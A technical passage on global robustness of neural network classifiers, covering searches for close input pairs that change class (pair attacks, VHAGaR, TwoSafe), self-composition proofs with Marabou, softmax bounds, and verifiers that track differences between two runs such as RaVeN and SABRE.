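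Finding all the places where the class can change is another way to learn more than that a boundary exists. Naik, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*, divide the input space of a tree-based model into a finite number of regions and enumerate those where a small change to some of the features can flip the class. Their tool, XCount, splits this task into smaller problems and solves them separately. The result can show whether a model has a few fragile regions or many, whereas a search for one pair would succeed in either case.

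### Confident pairs and realistic pairs

Halving fails when the pair must meet a confidence threshold, because it moves both inputs towards the boundary, where confidence is low. The inputs 0 and 0.0625 have confidences of 50% and 51.6%, so any threshold above 52% excludes the pair.

A pair can violate the symmetric definition only where the scores change steeply. If the classifier is more than τ confident of one class at x and of another at x′, the difference between the two classes' scores must change by more than 2 ln(τ/(1 − τ)) from x to x′, or about 2.2 at τ = 0.75. With ε = 0.1, the score difference in the line example can change by only 0.1, so no such pair exists. An image classifier's boundary is a large surface, and the scores change much more steeply across some parts of it than others. Halving ends wherever the segment crosses this surface, and the scores may change too gradually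 there, so a search for confident pairs has to look for the steep places.

Such places may be common when each input has many entries and distance is measured in L∞, because every entry can move by ε at once. Athavale and colleagues tested a network that recognises activities such as walking from 561 sensor readings. With ε = 0.01 and τ = 0.6, their 2026 verifier, TwoSafe, took no more than 11 seconds to find a pair that the network assigned to different classes, each with more than 60% confidence. The score difference had to change by more than 0.81 between the two inputs. If all 561 readings contribute equally, a slope of about 0.14 per reading is enough.

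The paper lists the asymmetric definition as inconclusive at the same ε and τ because that run exhausted the computer's memory. But the pair also violates this definition, since the classifier is confident on both inputs and assigns them different classes.

Requiring realistic inputs also makes the search harder. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022) describes a classifier trained on 66 million images generated by a program, so the researchers knew exactly which images were possible. Ordinary adversarial examples were still common, but the program could not have produced them. Restricting the search to possible images made the attack over 90% less effective. The images that remained vulnerable were harder for people to classify and closer to the true boundary between the classes. A search for realistic pairs would therefore probably find fewer violations, and a larger share of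 them would be ambiguous.

A search for a pair that disagrees has to find two unknown inputs. An ordinary attack on a 784-pixel image starts from a known image with a known class and adjusts 784 numbers by at most ε each. A pair search has to set 1,568 numbers, half of which can range over the whole domain. It also has no reference label, so it has to choose a starting class and a target class. With ten classes, there are 90 combinations.

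### Why independent random inputs are almost never close

The simplest search would draw many random inputs and compare them with one another. Suppose each input has d entries, drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. For a single entry, the values u and v of two inputs form a random point in a unit square. They differ by more than ε in two triangular corners of the square, which together have the area (1 − ε)². So they are within ε with probability 1 − (1 − ε)² = 2ε − ε². All d entries must be within ε at once, which gives

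Pr( ‖x − x′‖∞ ≤ ε ) = (2ε − ε²)^d

For d = 10 and ε = 0.05, the probability that a random pair of inputs is close is 0.0975¹⁰, or about 7.8 × 10⁻¹¹. A sample of 100,000 inputs contains about five billion pairs, of which 0.4 are close on average. For d = 784 and ε = 0.1, the probability is about 10⁻⁵⁶⁵. A tester would need around 10²⁸³ images to expect one close pair, and the two images in it would probably have the same class.

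Real images are less scattered than random ones, but MNIST images with different labels are still too far apart to form violating pairs at this ε.

Practical methods therefore draw one input and create the other by changing it slightly, as metamorphic testing does. Every pair is then close, but a random change rarely moves the input in a direction that changes the prediction. In the earlier brightness example, random neighbours disagreed for 0.6% of images, although 67% of the images had a neighbour that disagreed. Gradients help find a better direction because they show how the scores respond to a small change in each entry. For the brightness classifier, the gradient shows that raising any pixel's value makes "bright" more likely, and that raising all of them together is the most effective change.

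### Moving both inputs in turn

Hu, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Global Adversarial Attacks for Assessing Deep Learning Robustness*, adapted ordinary gradient attacks to search for pairs. They start with an image and a slightly changed copy. They hold the second image fixed and move the first to make its output as different as possible from the class predicted at the second, while keeping the two within ε of each other. Then they swap the images' roles and repeat. The predicted class of one image serves as the missing reference label for the other. Because both images move, the pair can end up far from where it started.

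The pair search ran for 100 rounds from each of 100 test images, and a round counted as successful if the network assigned the two images different classes at the end. The networks had been trained against ordinary adversarial examples. On MNIST, at ε = 0.1, an ordinary attack succeeded on 3.9% of test images, while the pair search succeeded in 99.5% of rounds. On CIFAR-10, at ε = 0.005, the figures were 21.2% and 98.3%.

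Hu and colleagues conclude that such training offers little or no defence against these pairs. But no training could remove them all from a non-constant classifier, so the success rates show that the search works without showing that these networks are unusually fragile.

The final losses averaged 8.6 for the MNIST network above. If the loss is the usual cross-entropy, a value of 8.6 means that the network gives one image a softmax value of only about 0.02% for the class it predicts for the other. If both images were very close to a boundary, this value would be near 50%. The search must therefore have found places where the scores change steeply, which a search for confident pairs also needs to find.

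A gradient search can get stuck where every small step makes the result worse. Hu and colleagues therefore added a random search that describes each pair by its centre and the difference between its two images. The centre can move freely, and each entry of the difference is set to ε or −ε, usually with the sign suggested by the gradient, so the pair always stays within the distance limit. Each round draws 59 pairs, picks the one with the largest loss, and moves there or stays put, with probabilities that favour large losses. In seven of eight comparisons with the gradient method, this search reached a larger loss from most starting images.

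### The hyper-adversarial attack

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen also move both inputs, but they do so simultaneously and for thousands of pairs. Their hyper-adversarial attack is part of VHAGaR, a verifier for the minimal globally robust bound, the smallest gap in scores that rules out a change of class. For a class c, a target class t and a type of perturbation, the attack looks for an input of class c that some permitted perturbation moves to class t. The gap at that input should be as large as possible. It works as follows:

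1. Add an equal number of random images to a data set and run the network on all of them. Sort the images of class c by their gap and select 10,000 at even intervals along the list.
2. Give each selected image x two sets of variables. One changes x itself, and the other sets the perturbation that turns x into the second input, x′.
3. For each pair, compute gap_c(x) + λ × min(gap_t(x′), m). Here gap_c(x) is the lead of class c over the best other class at x, gap_t(x′) is the lead of class t at x′, and m is a small positive number.
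4. Use gradient steps to change x and the perturbation together so that the sum over all pairs increases, keeping each perturbation within its permitted range.
5. Keep the pairs in which x has class c and x′ has class t. The largest gap at any of these x is a lower bound on the minimal globally robust bound.

The two terms usually pull x in opposite directions, because an input with a large gap is harder to move to another class. The method adjusts λ so that the second term pulls about 1% harder than the first, so the search changes the class of x′ first. Once class t leads by m at x′, the second term stops growing, and further steps only raise the confidence at x.

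In the line example, let c be A, let t be B, and let the perturbation shift x by up to 1.5. Starting from x = 4, the steps move the shift to −1.5, but x′ = 2.5 still has class A. The stronger second term then lowers x until x′ crosses into class B, which happens when x is just below 1.5. Starting from x = 0.5, x′ reaches class B early, so the search can then raise x until it also comes close to the true bound of 1.5.

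The paper's example uses a small network with 16 inputs and a perturbation that blackens one pixel. Six starting inputs with gaps from 1 to 6 all converge to the true value, 2, and those that start near 2 converge soonest. Since the true value isn't known in advance, the starting inputs should have varied gaps, so that some of the 10,000 are likely to start near it.

### How much better than sampling?

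Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen compared VHAGaR with two sampling methods on networks that classify digits, clothing and CIFAR-10 images. One method perturbed all 70,000 images of a data set and recorded the largest gap at which the class changed. The other did the same for 70,000 random inputs but reported the average gap. VHAGaR's lower bounds were 9.2 times as high as those from the data set and 25.6 times as high as those from random inputs. On one MNIST network, with each pixel changing by up to 0.05, VHAGaR's bound was 23% of the largest possible gap, compared with 12% from the data set and 3.4% from random inputs.

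The factor of 25.6 overstates the advantage because it compares VHAGaR's maximum with an average. The largest gap among the same random inputs would have been a fairer comparison, and it can't be lower than the average.

The factor of 9.2 arises partly because VHAGaR searches all possible images, including noise, while the first sampling method uses only real ones. On one MNIST network, no real image has a gap above 42% of the maximum, so sampling could not have returned a higher bound. The sampled figure may be more relevant to someone who cares only about real digits, even though it is a poor estimate of VHAGaR's bound. Sampling was also over a hundred times faster.

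Both factors are for VHAGaR as a whole, which combines the attack with an exact solver that runs for up to three hours. A separate test removed only the attack. For MNIST networks, the table shows the first useful lower bound with and without the attack, and the final bound, all as percentages of the largest possible gap.

| Perturbation | First bound, with attack | First bound, without | Final bound, both |
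|---|---|---|---|
| Brightening by up to 1, smaller network | 39% after 6 s | 30% after 72 s | 48% |
| Brightening by up to 1, larger network | 36% after 42 s | 31% after 390 s | 44% |
| Black 3 × 3 square near the centre | 7% after 9 s | 6% after 18 s | 9% |
| Shift by three pixels each way | 90% after 0.6 s | 67% after 6 s | 93% |

On average, the attack gave a first bound 1.2 times as high in less than a sixth of the time, and the whole computation finished 1.7 times as fast. But after three hours, the bounds were the same with or without the attack, so the attack only saves time, and the final advantage over sampling comes from the solver.

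### When the search finds nothing

Anyone can check a violating pair by running the network on both inputs, measuring the distance between them and comparing the outputs. This check matters for tools that analyze an approximation of the network, because the pairs they find may not violate the property on the network itself. TwoSafe runs the network on each candidate pair before reporting it. An older tool by some of the same researchers reported several pairs that Athavale and colleagues later found to be spurious. Its approximation of the softmax can be off by up to 0.40 for a network with five classes.

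No similar check exists for a search that finds nothing. Suppose a classifier of numbers from −10 to 10 confidently predicts A everywhere except within an interval 0.001 wide, where the score of B rises to a sharp peak and the classifier confidently predicts B. Three ReLU units can produce this peak. Halving can't start from −10 and 10, because both have class A. The scores are constant outside the interval, so the gradient there is zero and gives no direction to search. If 10,000 inputs are chosen at random, the chance that they all miss the interval is about 61%. All three methods could therefore find nothing, although the classifier has confident violating pairs at every ε of 0.001 or more.

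More starting inputs and better search methods make the search less likely to miss a violation, but the tester doesn't know how narrow the regions containing the remaining violations might be. A random sample with no violations gives an upper limit on how common they are among inputs drawn the same way. A failed gradient search gives no such limit, because its steps don't sample inputs from a known distribution.

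TwoSafe's results on the activity network show the difference between failing to find a pair and proving that none exists. At ε = 0.01, it found a confident pair for τ = 0.6. For 0.7 and 0.8, it ran for two hours without finding a pair or a proof. For 0.9, it proved in 11 seconds that no pair exists. A tool that could only search would have reported that it found no pair for 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9.

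## Proving that no violating pair exists by analysing two copies of the network

To show that no violating pair exists, a proof must cover every pair of close inputs. Verifiers for local robustness analyse one run of the network at a time, but a violation involves two runs. Researchers in computer security solved the same problem for ordinary programs by combining two runs into a single run.

*Secure Information Flow by Self-Composition* (Barthe, D'Argenio and Rezk, 2004) gives a method for proving non-interference, the requirement that a program's public outputs don't depend on its secret inputs. The method copies the program, renames every variable in the copy, and runs the copy after the original. Suppose a program reports whether a typed code matches a secret PIN. The combined program does this for two pairs of code and PIN. If the codes are the same but the PINs differ, the two reports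 can differ. A single run of the combined program then shows the leak, so a tool that can only check single runs can look for it.

A useful PIN check has to leak whether the code matches the PIN. Barthe and colleagues therefore relax the requirement so that it applies to two runs only if both codes match their PINs or neither does. Some definitions of global robustness similarly exempt inputs near a decision boundary.

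Self-composition turns a 2-safety property of a neural network into an ordinary safety property of a larger network made of two copies with the same weights. One copy receives x and the other receives x′. Constraints keep x and x′ within ε of each other, and a solver looks for values that give them different classes. If the solver proves that there are none, the original network has no violating pair.

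### The line example as a set of constraints

The line example needs only two ReLU units per copy, because x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). Katz and colleagues use a network of the same size, whose output also equals its input, to explain Reluplex. Let inputs range from −10 to 10, let ε be 1.5, and exempt inputs that the classifier assigns to A with a gap below g. The constraints for a violation are then

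first copy: p = ReLU(x), q = ReLU(−x), s = p − q

second copy: p′ = ReLU(x′), q′ = ReLU(−x′), s′ = p′ − q′

domain: −10 ≤ x ≤ 10, −10 ≤ x′ ≤ 10

close inputs: −1.5 ≤ x − x′ ≤ 1.5

different classes: s ≥ g, s′ ≤ 0

The last line requires A at x, with a gap of at least g, and B or a tie at x′. For g = 1.4, a solver can return x = 1.45 and x′ = −0.05. For g = 1.6, there is no solution. To have s ≥ 1.6, the unit p must be on, which makes x positive and switches q off, so s = x and x ≥ 1.6. In the second copy, every combination of on and off units that allows s′ ≤ 0 also requires x′ ≤ 0. The inputs are then at least 1.6 apart, so the limit of 1.5 rules out every such pair.

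### Why two copies cost more than twice as much

A network with n units has up to 2ⁿ combinations of on and off units, and analysing two copies squares this maximum to 2²ⁿ. For one of the aircraft networks with 300 units, the maximum rises from about 2 × 10⁹⁰ to about 4 × 10¹⁸⁰.

A wider domain also increases the computation needed. A local query about the line example at x₀ = 0.5 with ε = 0.2 restricts x to the interval from 0.3 to 0.7. There, the first unit is always on and the second is always off, so the solver has only one case to check. In the global query above, x and x′ can each lie on either side of 0. None of the four units has a fixed state at the start, so there are up to 16 cases.

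Reluplex tries to avoid splitting a problem into cases. It begins with the linear constraints alone and lets a unit's output temporarily be inconsistent with its input. It then repairs these inconsistencies one by one, and splits on a unit's on and off states only after repairing that unit five times. On the aircraft networks, Katz and colleagues found that splitting about 10% of the units was often enough to fix the states of all the others. More units need splitting as the input region grows. Even with a single copy of the network, Reluplex timed out on one property that covered a large input region.

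In their other 2017 paper, Katz and colleagues write that these computational demands limited Reluplex to a few dozen units in global queries, compared with several hundred in local ones. They suggest dividing the domain into parts in which many units have a fixed state, and checking the parts on separate computers. But if both inputs must lie in the same part, this misses pairs on opposite sides of a border. A complete check must confine only x to the part and let x′ lie up to ε outside it.

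A finding of "no solution" is also harder to check than a violating pair. Reluplex calculates with rounded numbers and corrects the accumulated error when it grows too large. As safeguards for later versions, Katz and colleagues proposed repeating the calculation in exact arithmetic and producing a proof that a separate program could check.

### Adding the softmax

Athavale and colleagues built their 2024 verifier on Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, to prove that a network satisfies the asymmetric definition, which requires agreement wherever at least one of two close inputs has confidence above τ. Marabou handles linear constraints, ReLU, maxima and absolute values, but not the exponentials in the softmax. It also cannot state that two classes differ, so the researchers run one query per class. The query for class i searches for an input x to which the network assigns class i with confidence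 above τ, and a close input x′ at which some other class has a higher value than i.

To replace the softmax, they first rewrite it with the sigmoid function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). Dividing the numerator and denominator of the softmax by e^(sᵢ) gives

softmaxᵢ = σ(sᵢ − L), where L = ln(sum of e^(sⱼ) over all j ≠ i)

L is the log-sum-exp of the rival scores. Let m be the highest of them. The sum has n − 1 positive terms, the largest of which is e^m, so it lies between e^m and (n − 1)e^m. Taking logarithms gives

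m ≤ L ≤ m + ln(n − 1)

Since σ increases with its argument, a larger L makes the softmax value smaller:

σ(sᵢ − m − ln(n − 1)) ≤ softmaxᵢ ≤ σ(sᵢ − m)

The main text of the paper has a plus sign before the logarithm in the lower bound, but the error formula in its appendix requires a minus. For the scores (2, 1, 0), the true confidence is 66.5%, and the bounds with the minus sign are 57.6% and 73.1%. With a plus sign, the lower bound would be 84.5%, which is above the true confidence.

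The sigmoid is still a curve, so the verifier replaces it with 35 straight segments that stay within 0.005 of it. Marabou can handle these segments as the maximum of several lines in the lower half, where the curve bends upwards, and as the minimum of several lines in the upper half, where it bends downwards.

How far apart can the two softmax bounds be? Write r = e^(−(sᵢ − m)), which lies between 0 and 1 for the winning class. The distance between the bounds is

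1/(1 + r) − 1/(1 + (n − 1)r)

With more than two classes, this is largest at r = 1/√(n − 1), where it equals

(n − 2) / (√(n − 1) + 1)²

The total error is at most this value plus twice the error of the sigmoid approximation. The formula gives 0 for two classes, 0.17 for three, and 0.5 for ten. Athavale and colleagues say that this growth limits their tool to networks with two to five classes.

### When a proof about the approximation counts

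The approximate confidence can be lower than the real one, so a proof for approximate confidence above τ might not cover every input whose real confidence is above τ. Athavale and colleagues therefore lower the threshold by the total error. If the approximate network has no violating pair above this lower threshold, the real network has none above τ. Their theorem also assumes that the approximate confidence exceeds 1/2, which ensures that both networks predict the same class.

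The printed proof uses this agreement for x′ as well as for x, even though the definition allows x′ to have any confidence. This gap is easy to close when there are few classes, because the approximate value of each class rises with its lead over the highest-scoring other class. The class with the highest score therefore also has the highest approximate value, whatever the confidence.

Subtracting the largest possible error from the threshold also makes the query stricter than necessary. As shown earlier, any input with confidence above τ has a gap above ln(τ/(1 − τ)), and a solver could use this linear condition directly, without a sigmoid. For three classes and τ = 0.9, the solver would then examine inputs with a gap above 2.20. Lowering the threshold by 0.17 makes it examine all inputs with a gap above about 1.68, so it may find a violation that is irrelevant to the original question.

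### Four small networks

The tests used networks with up to 50 units, trained on four tabular datasets about people. The datasets were German Credit, used to predict credit risk (71% accuracy); Adult, for income (77%); Law School, for bar-exam results (94%); and COMPAS, for whether a defendant will reoffend (74%). COMPAS has three classes and the others have two.

The German Credit queries that produced violations below 0.7 and proofs above 0.75 used ε between 0.001 and 1. A binary search over thresholds, accurate to 0.05, reached 0.75 in 45 seconds. For the other three networks, Athavale and colleagues report proofs at thresholds above 0.5, each taking at most 50 seconds.

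The same method can check fairness. The two inputs must then differ in a protected feature and be close in all others.

| Network | Protected feature | τ | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | Gender | 0.5 | proof | 10 s |
| German Credit | Age | 0.5 | proof | 11 s |
| COMPAS | Gender | 0.5 | violation | 7 s |
| COMPAS | Ethnicity | 0.5 | violation | 18 s |
| COMPAS | Ethnicity | 0.99 | violation | 26 s |
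| COMPAS | Ethnicity | 0.999 | proof | 2 h 51 min |

The researchers ran the COMPAS network on a violating pair for ethnicity and found a real confidence of 0.969, so the network is unfair in this sense at every threshold below that. They conclude that it is fair above 0.999 and leave the range in between undecided.

The proof at 0.999 needs checking because it is hard to reconcile with this pair, which is certainly a violation. Under the paper's method, certifying 0.999 means finding no violation at an approximate confidence above 0.828. With three classes, a real confidence of 96.9% corresponds to an approximate one of at least 93%, so that query should have found the pair. The implementation may have used the upper bound instead, since the paper's description of it subtracts the highest rival score but doesn't mention the logarithm. Even then, the sigmoid's error of up to 0.005 is larger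 than the 0.001 between the threshold and full confidence.

### From "for all" to a maximum

A verifier that answers yes or no needs a new query for every threshold. VHAGaR looks for the threshold itself, the minimal globally robust bound. By definition, this is the smallest gap g that satisfies a condition on every input and every permitted perturbation, and optimisation programs can't handle a "for every" that ranges over infinitely many inputs. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen therefore search from the other side:

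maximise g, such that some input x of class c has a gap of at least g, and some permitted perturbation of x has another class

The largest gap at which a violation exists is below the smallest gap at which none exists by only the computer's numerical precision. If no perturbation changes the class, the maximisation has no solution, and the researchers set its answer to 0.

VHAGaR writes the maximisation as a mixed-integer program, in which the constraints are mostly linear but some variables must be whole numbers. Each ReLU unit gets a variable a that is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off. For the unit p = ReLU(x) in the line example, with x between −10 and 10, the constraints are

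p ≥ 0, p ≥ x, p ≤ 10a, p ≤ x + 10(1 − a)

If a = 1, the second and fourth constraints force p = x. If a = 0, the first and third force p = 0. The other three units have similar constraints. The program for class A combines these constraints with the earlier ones and maximises g, which is now a variable.

Any violating pair gives a lower bound on the answer. In the line example, the pair x = 1 and x′ = −0.3 gives a lower bound of 1. To get an upper bound, the solver can let each a take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem easy but allows impossible combinations. This relaxed problem has a maximum of about 7.42. Requiring q′ to be either fully on or fully off lowers the maximum to 5.75, and requiring the same of p lowers it to 1.5. If a tie counts as a change of class, the pair x = 1.5 and x′ = 0 raises the lower bound to 1.5 as well, so the answer is 1.5 and the solver can stop.

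A user can stop the solver at any time and still have a valid result, since the true value lies between the two bounds. For instance, bounds of 1 and 5.75 prove that no input with a gap above 5.75 can change class. A yes-or-no query that runs out of time provides no such bounds. VHAGaR runs one optimisation for each possible target class and uses the hyper-adversarial attack to get an initial lower bound.

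### What the two copies have in common

The two copies process nearly the same input, so many of their units must behave alike. VHAGaR adds these dependencies to the program as constraints. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen illustrate this with a network of 16 pixels, four units in its first layer and two in its second. The perturbation blackens the corner pixel:

1. The other 15 pixels are identical in both copies, and the corner pixel can only be darker in the second.
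2. Three of the four units in the first layer don't use the corner pixel, so they have the same value and the same on/off state in both copies.
3. The remaining unit gives the corner pixel a positive weight, so its value in the second copy can't be higher than in the first. If it is off in the first copy, it is off in the second.
4. One unit in the second layer gives that unit a positive weight, so its value also can't rise. The other gives it a negative weight, so its value can't fall.

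Without dependencies, the 12 units in the two copies have 2¹² = 4,096 combinations of on and off. The three identical pairs have two combinations each instead of four, and the other three pairs have three each, because an inequality rules one out. That leaves 2³ × 3³ = 216 combinations.

VHAGaR finds many dependencies by following the weights in this way. For other pairs of corresponding units, it compares the ranges of their possible values, or solves a smaller optimisation problem to check whether their difference can change sign. If it misses a dependency, the search takes longer but the bounds remain valid.

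The benefit depends on the perturbation. The table shows the bounds for an MNIST network with 550 units, as percentages of the largest possible gap. Neither version used the attack, and the times are averages over pairs of classes with a limit of three hours.

| Perturbation | Without dependencies | With dependencies |
|---|---|---|
| Black 3 × 3 square near the centre | 4–24% after 180 min | 9% after 0.9 min |
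| Any change within a 3 × 3 square near the centre | 13–34% after 180 min | 13% after 0.9 min |
| Brightening by up to 1 | 44–49% after 91 min | 44% after 53 min |
| Shift by three pixels each way | 93% after 0.5 min | 93% after 0.3 min |

Dependencies help most when a perturbation leaves most pixels unchanged. They probably help least with the L∞ perturbation, in which every pixel can move up or down independently, so no pixel has to be equal, or even consistently darker, in the second copy. With changes of up to 0.05 per pixel, even the full version of VHAGaR still had bounds of 23% and 44% for this network after three hours. For the same perturbation on an MNIST network with 2,077 units, both bounds reached 25% in about five minutes, so network size alone doesn't explain the difficulty.

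### VHAGaR against Marabou

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen compared VHAGaR with Marabou on six networks. Four classify MNIST digits and have 20, 100, 550 and 2,077 units. One classifies Fashion-MNIST clothing images and has 550 units, and one classifies CIFAR-10 images and has 664. With a three-hour limit, the average distance between the lower and upper bounds was 1.9 for VHAGaR and 154.7 for Marabou. The paper doesn't say what these distances measure, but differences in score fit its detailed results best. VHAGaR was 130.6 times as fast.

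The comparison is less even than it looks. Marabou returns only yes or no for a given gap, so the researchers had to run it in a binary search. Its average upper bound was above 100% of the largest possible gap for every network and perturbation in the main results. No input can have a gap that large, so on average these bounds guaranteed nothing. The figure of 154.7 therefore depends partly on how far above the possible range the binary search stopped. It still shows that two copies and a general-purpose verifier were not enough for these networks.

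On the 550-unit digit network, VHAGaR found the exact bound for a black 3 × 3 square that might change the prediction from 2 to 3. Without the dependencies and the attack, the same optimisation program left the bounds 10.1 apart after three hours, compared with 86.6 for Marabou. Most of the improvement over Marabou in this case therefore came from the optimisation program, and the rest came from the dependencies and the attack.

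VHAGaR has difficulty with contrast changes because they multiply two unknowns, the pixel value and the amount of change, which makes the constraints quadratic. On the network with only 20 units, it used the full three hours on contrast without closing the gap between its bounds, although they were close, at 0.4% and 0.8% for an increase of up to 50%. For rotation, it handles only one fixed angle at a time.

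### Networks that generate the pairs

Both of these tools needed special code to handle two copies of the network. Boetius and Leue avoid this by attaching two small networks to the tested one. The front network generates the close pairs, and the end network's output is negative exactly when a pair is a violation.

Neither of these auxiliary networks needs training, because they compute exact formulas. Their main building block is the maximum of two numbers, which a ReLU unit can produce:

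max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + b

Minima and absolute values follow from this. To translate a logical condition, the end network uses a maximum for "or" and a minimum for "and". In the line example, a pair satisfies the requirement for class A if the gap at x is at most g or the score at x′ is at least 0, with ties counted in the classifier's favour. The end network therefore computes

max(g − s, s′)

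For ε = 1.5 and g = 1.6, the minimum is 0.05, at x = 1.55 and x′ = 0.05, so the requirement holds. For g = 1.4, the minimum falls to −0.05 at x = 1.45 and x′ = −0.05, which is the violating pair from before.

The definition with abstention requires that the network abstain on x, abstain on x′, or give both the same class. The end network takes the maximum of three numbers, one for each of these alternatives. For fairness, Boetius and Leue use one copy of the tested network for each value of the protected feature, and the front network feeds each copy the same person with a different value.

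The paper proves that the combined network meets its one-run requirement exactly when the original network meets the global robustness requirement. The construction therefore adds no approximation error, unlike the softmax approximation. Because the two copies run side by side, the verifier must accept networks with branches. The paper names α,β-CROWN, which already accepts them, as a promising candidate.

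Boetius and Leue report no experiments. They expect the construction to be useful for comparing general verifiers with specialised ones, and for requirements that have no specialised verifier yet. The construction doesn't make the proof easier, because the combined network still contains two full copies and the front network covers the whole domain.

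## Proving it by bounding the difference between two runs

When a solver analyses two full copies of a network, the only link between them at first is that their inputs are close. VHAGaR adds links between corresponding units whose values must be equal or ordered, but few pairs meet this condition when every input entry can move up or down independently. Other verifiers link all corresponding units by computing, layer by layer, how far apart their values can be.

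### What subtraction loses

As an example, a single ReLU unit receives input x in one run and x′ in the other. Both inputs lie between −10 and 10, and they differ by at most 1.5. In each run, the unit's output lies between 0 and 10. If we bound the runs separately and subtract, we can conclude only that the difference in outputs lies between −10 and 10. A difference of 10 would need one input at 10 and the other at 0 or below, but the separate bounds ignore the fact that the inputs are at most 1.5 apart.

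We now track the difference d = x − x′, which lies between −1.5 and 1.5. If the unit is on in both runs, the outputs also differ by d. If the unit is off in both, the outputs are equal. If it is on in only one, they differ by some amount between 0 and d. The outputs therefore never differ by more than 1.5.

The score in the line example is ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). Separate ranges for the two runs allow it to differ by up to 20. Tracking the difference at each unit gives a bound of 1.5 + 1.5 = 3, although the true maximum is 1.5. The layer-by-layer Lipschitz bound of 2 also gives 3 at this distance. Verifiers can tighten this bound by also using each unit's range within a single run. For example, if the inputs ranged only from 2 to 10, the second unit would always output zero, so the bound would be exactly 1.5.

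### Interleaving the two copies

Wang, Huang and Zhu call their version the interleaving twin-network encoding. For every hidden unit, it adds a variable d for the difference between the two runs before the ReLU and a variable D for the difference after it. The relation between d and D replaces the ReLU constraint in the second copy of the network.

For each d, the possible values of D run from 0 to d. Plotted against d, they form two triangles that meet at the origin. Linear constraints can't describe this shape exactly, so the method encloses it between two lines. If d lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, the lines are

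l(u − d)/(u − l) ≤ D ≤ u(d − l)/(u − l)

For l = −0.15 and u = 0.15, they allow D to be as large as 0.075 when d = 0, even though the actual value of D is then 0.

The small network used earlier to illustrate score limits shows how much the encoding helps. Its inputs lie between −1 and 1, and it computes

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + 0.5x₂), h₂ = ReLU(−0.5x₁ + x₂), output = ReLU(h₁ − h₂)

At ε = 0.1, the output can change by at most 0.2. Separate analysis puts each hidden unit between 0 and 1.5 and the output in the same range, so the two outputs could differ by 1.5. Tracking differences gives a much smaller bound:

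1. The input to each hidden unit changes by at most 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.15, so h₁ and h₂ also change by at most 0.15.
2. Their difference h₁ − h₂ changes by at most 0.3.
3. The final ReLU can't increase this, so the output changes by at most 0.3.

This is still too large, because the two hidden units can't both change fully in opposite directions. Raising h₁ by 0.15 requires x₂ to rise, while lowering h₂ by 0.15 requires it to fall. A linear program that keeps the changes in x₁ and x₂ as variables partly accounts for this. Before the ReLUs, the changes in the two hidden units differ by at most 0.2. The enclosing lines halve that difference and add 0.075 per unit, giving 0.1 + 0.15 = 0.25. The output unit's lines then halve 0.25 and add 0.15, giving 0.275.

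For the same linear relaxation applied to each copy separately, the paper reports that the difference between the outputs lies between −2.85 and 1.5. A tighter range must be possible, because the paper also places each output between 0 and 1.44, so the two can differ by at most 1.44. Even that bound is about seven times the true maximum difference.

A single optimization program for a large network would take too long to solve, so the algorithm works through overlapping pieces of two or three layers. For each unit, it computes bounds on the value and on the difference between the two runs, then uses them in later pieces. It keeps the exact ReLU relation for a limited number of units, chosen where the enclosing lines could be least accurate. The number of programs grows linearly with the number of units, and the difficulty of each program grows exponentially only with the number of units kept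 exact.

Wang, Huang and Zhu first tested this on networks that predict a car's fuel consumption, with ε = 0.001. Reluplex and a mixed-integer program over two full copies of the network both give the exact η, if they finish.

| Hidden units | Reluplex | Exact program | Interleaved | Exact η | Proven η |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 s | 0.1 s | 0.3 s | 0.0583 | 0.0657 |
| 12 | 130 s | 0.2 s | 0.4 s | 0.0527 | 0.0722 |
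| 16 | 8 h | 0.8 s | 1 s | 0.0496 | 0.0653 |
| 32 | over 24 h | 74 s | 5 s | 0.0481 | 0.0673 |
| 64 | over 24 h | over 24 h | 50 s | unknown | 0.0731 |

Where the exact value is known, the proven bound is 13% to 40% higher. The method took 3.3 to 4.8 hours for each of three digit classifiers with 1,416 to 5,824 hidden units at ε = 2/255. For one output of the largest network, it proved a bound of η = 1.521, while a gradient attack around the data set's images changed that output by 0.519. The true value lies between these figures, and the gap may come from loose bounds, from the attack searching only near real images, or from both. According to Wang, Huang and Zhu's 2023 summary, a later version replaces the optimisation program with bound calculations on a graphics processor, takes less than three hours for each of the three networks, and narrows such gaps by 9% to 60%.

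The bound of 0.0568 in the cruise-control study came from the same algorithm. The network has five layers and takes colour images of 24 by 48 pixels, or 3,456 numbers. The domain gives each pixel its own lower and upper limit. The safety proof finds a set of distances and speeds that the car never leaves as long as the distance estimate stays within the allowed error. The proof assumes exact knowledge of the car's speed, and its limits on errors in the model of the car's motion come from simulations. In the simulated attacks at 10/255, about 17% of runs reached an unsafe state.

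### Splitting on the sign of a difference

In 2024, Debangshu Banerjee, Changming Xu and Gagandeep Singh introduced RaVeN, another verifier that tracks differences. Fukuda and colleagues explain that RaVeN uses the same two enclosing lines, but replaces them with tighter formulas where a unit's range allows. If a unit is certainly off in both runs, the difference after the ReLU is 0. If it is certainly on in both, the difference is unchanged. If it is on in the first run and off in the second, the difference equals the first run's value.

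RaVeN is fast, but when its bounds exceed the permitted η, the pair of inputs it returns may not be a real counterexample, so robustness is neither proved nor disproved.

The usual remedy in local verification is branch and bound, which splits the problem into two cases, computes tighter bounds for each, and keeps splitting until it has proved every case or found a real violation. Local verifiers split on whether a unit is on or off. With two runs, this fixes the unit's state in one run but may not fix it in the other. Fukuda and colleagues' tool, SABRE, instead splits on the sign of d. When d is known to be positive or zero, only one of the two triangles remains, and the constraints 0 ≤ D ≤ d describe it exactly.

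In their toy example, splitting on whether one unit is on or off leaves the output difference between −0.15 and 0.15. Splitting on the sign of that unit's difference, d, gives −0.067 to 0.15, which they describe as tighter. But swapping the two runs reverses the sign of every difference, so the range over both cases should be symmetric. The range they give probably covers only the case where d is positive, and the other case would give −0.15 to 0.067. If so, both methods still allow a difference of 0.15 after one split, and splitting on the sign of d narrows the range within each case without improving η.

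Each split doubles the work on that case, so the choice of unit matters. SABRE uses the dual of the linear program, a companion problem that gives a valid bound on the output difference as a sum of terms for individual units. It uses these terms to estimate, with little computation, how much each split would improve the bound, and picks the unit with the largest estimate.

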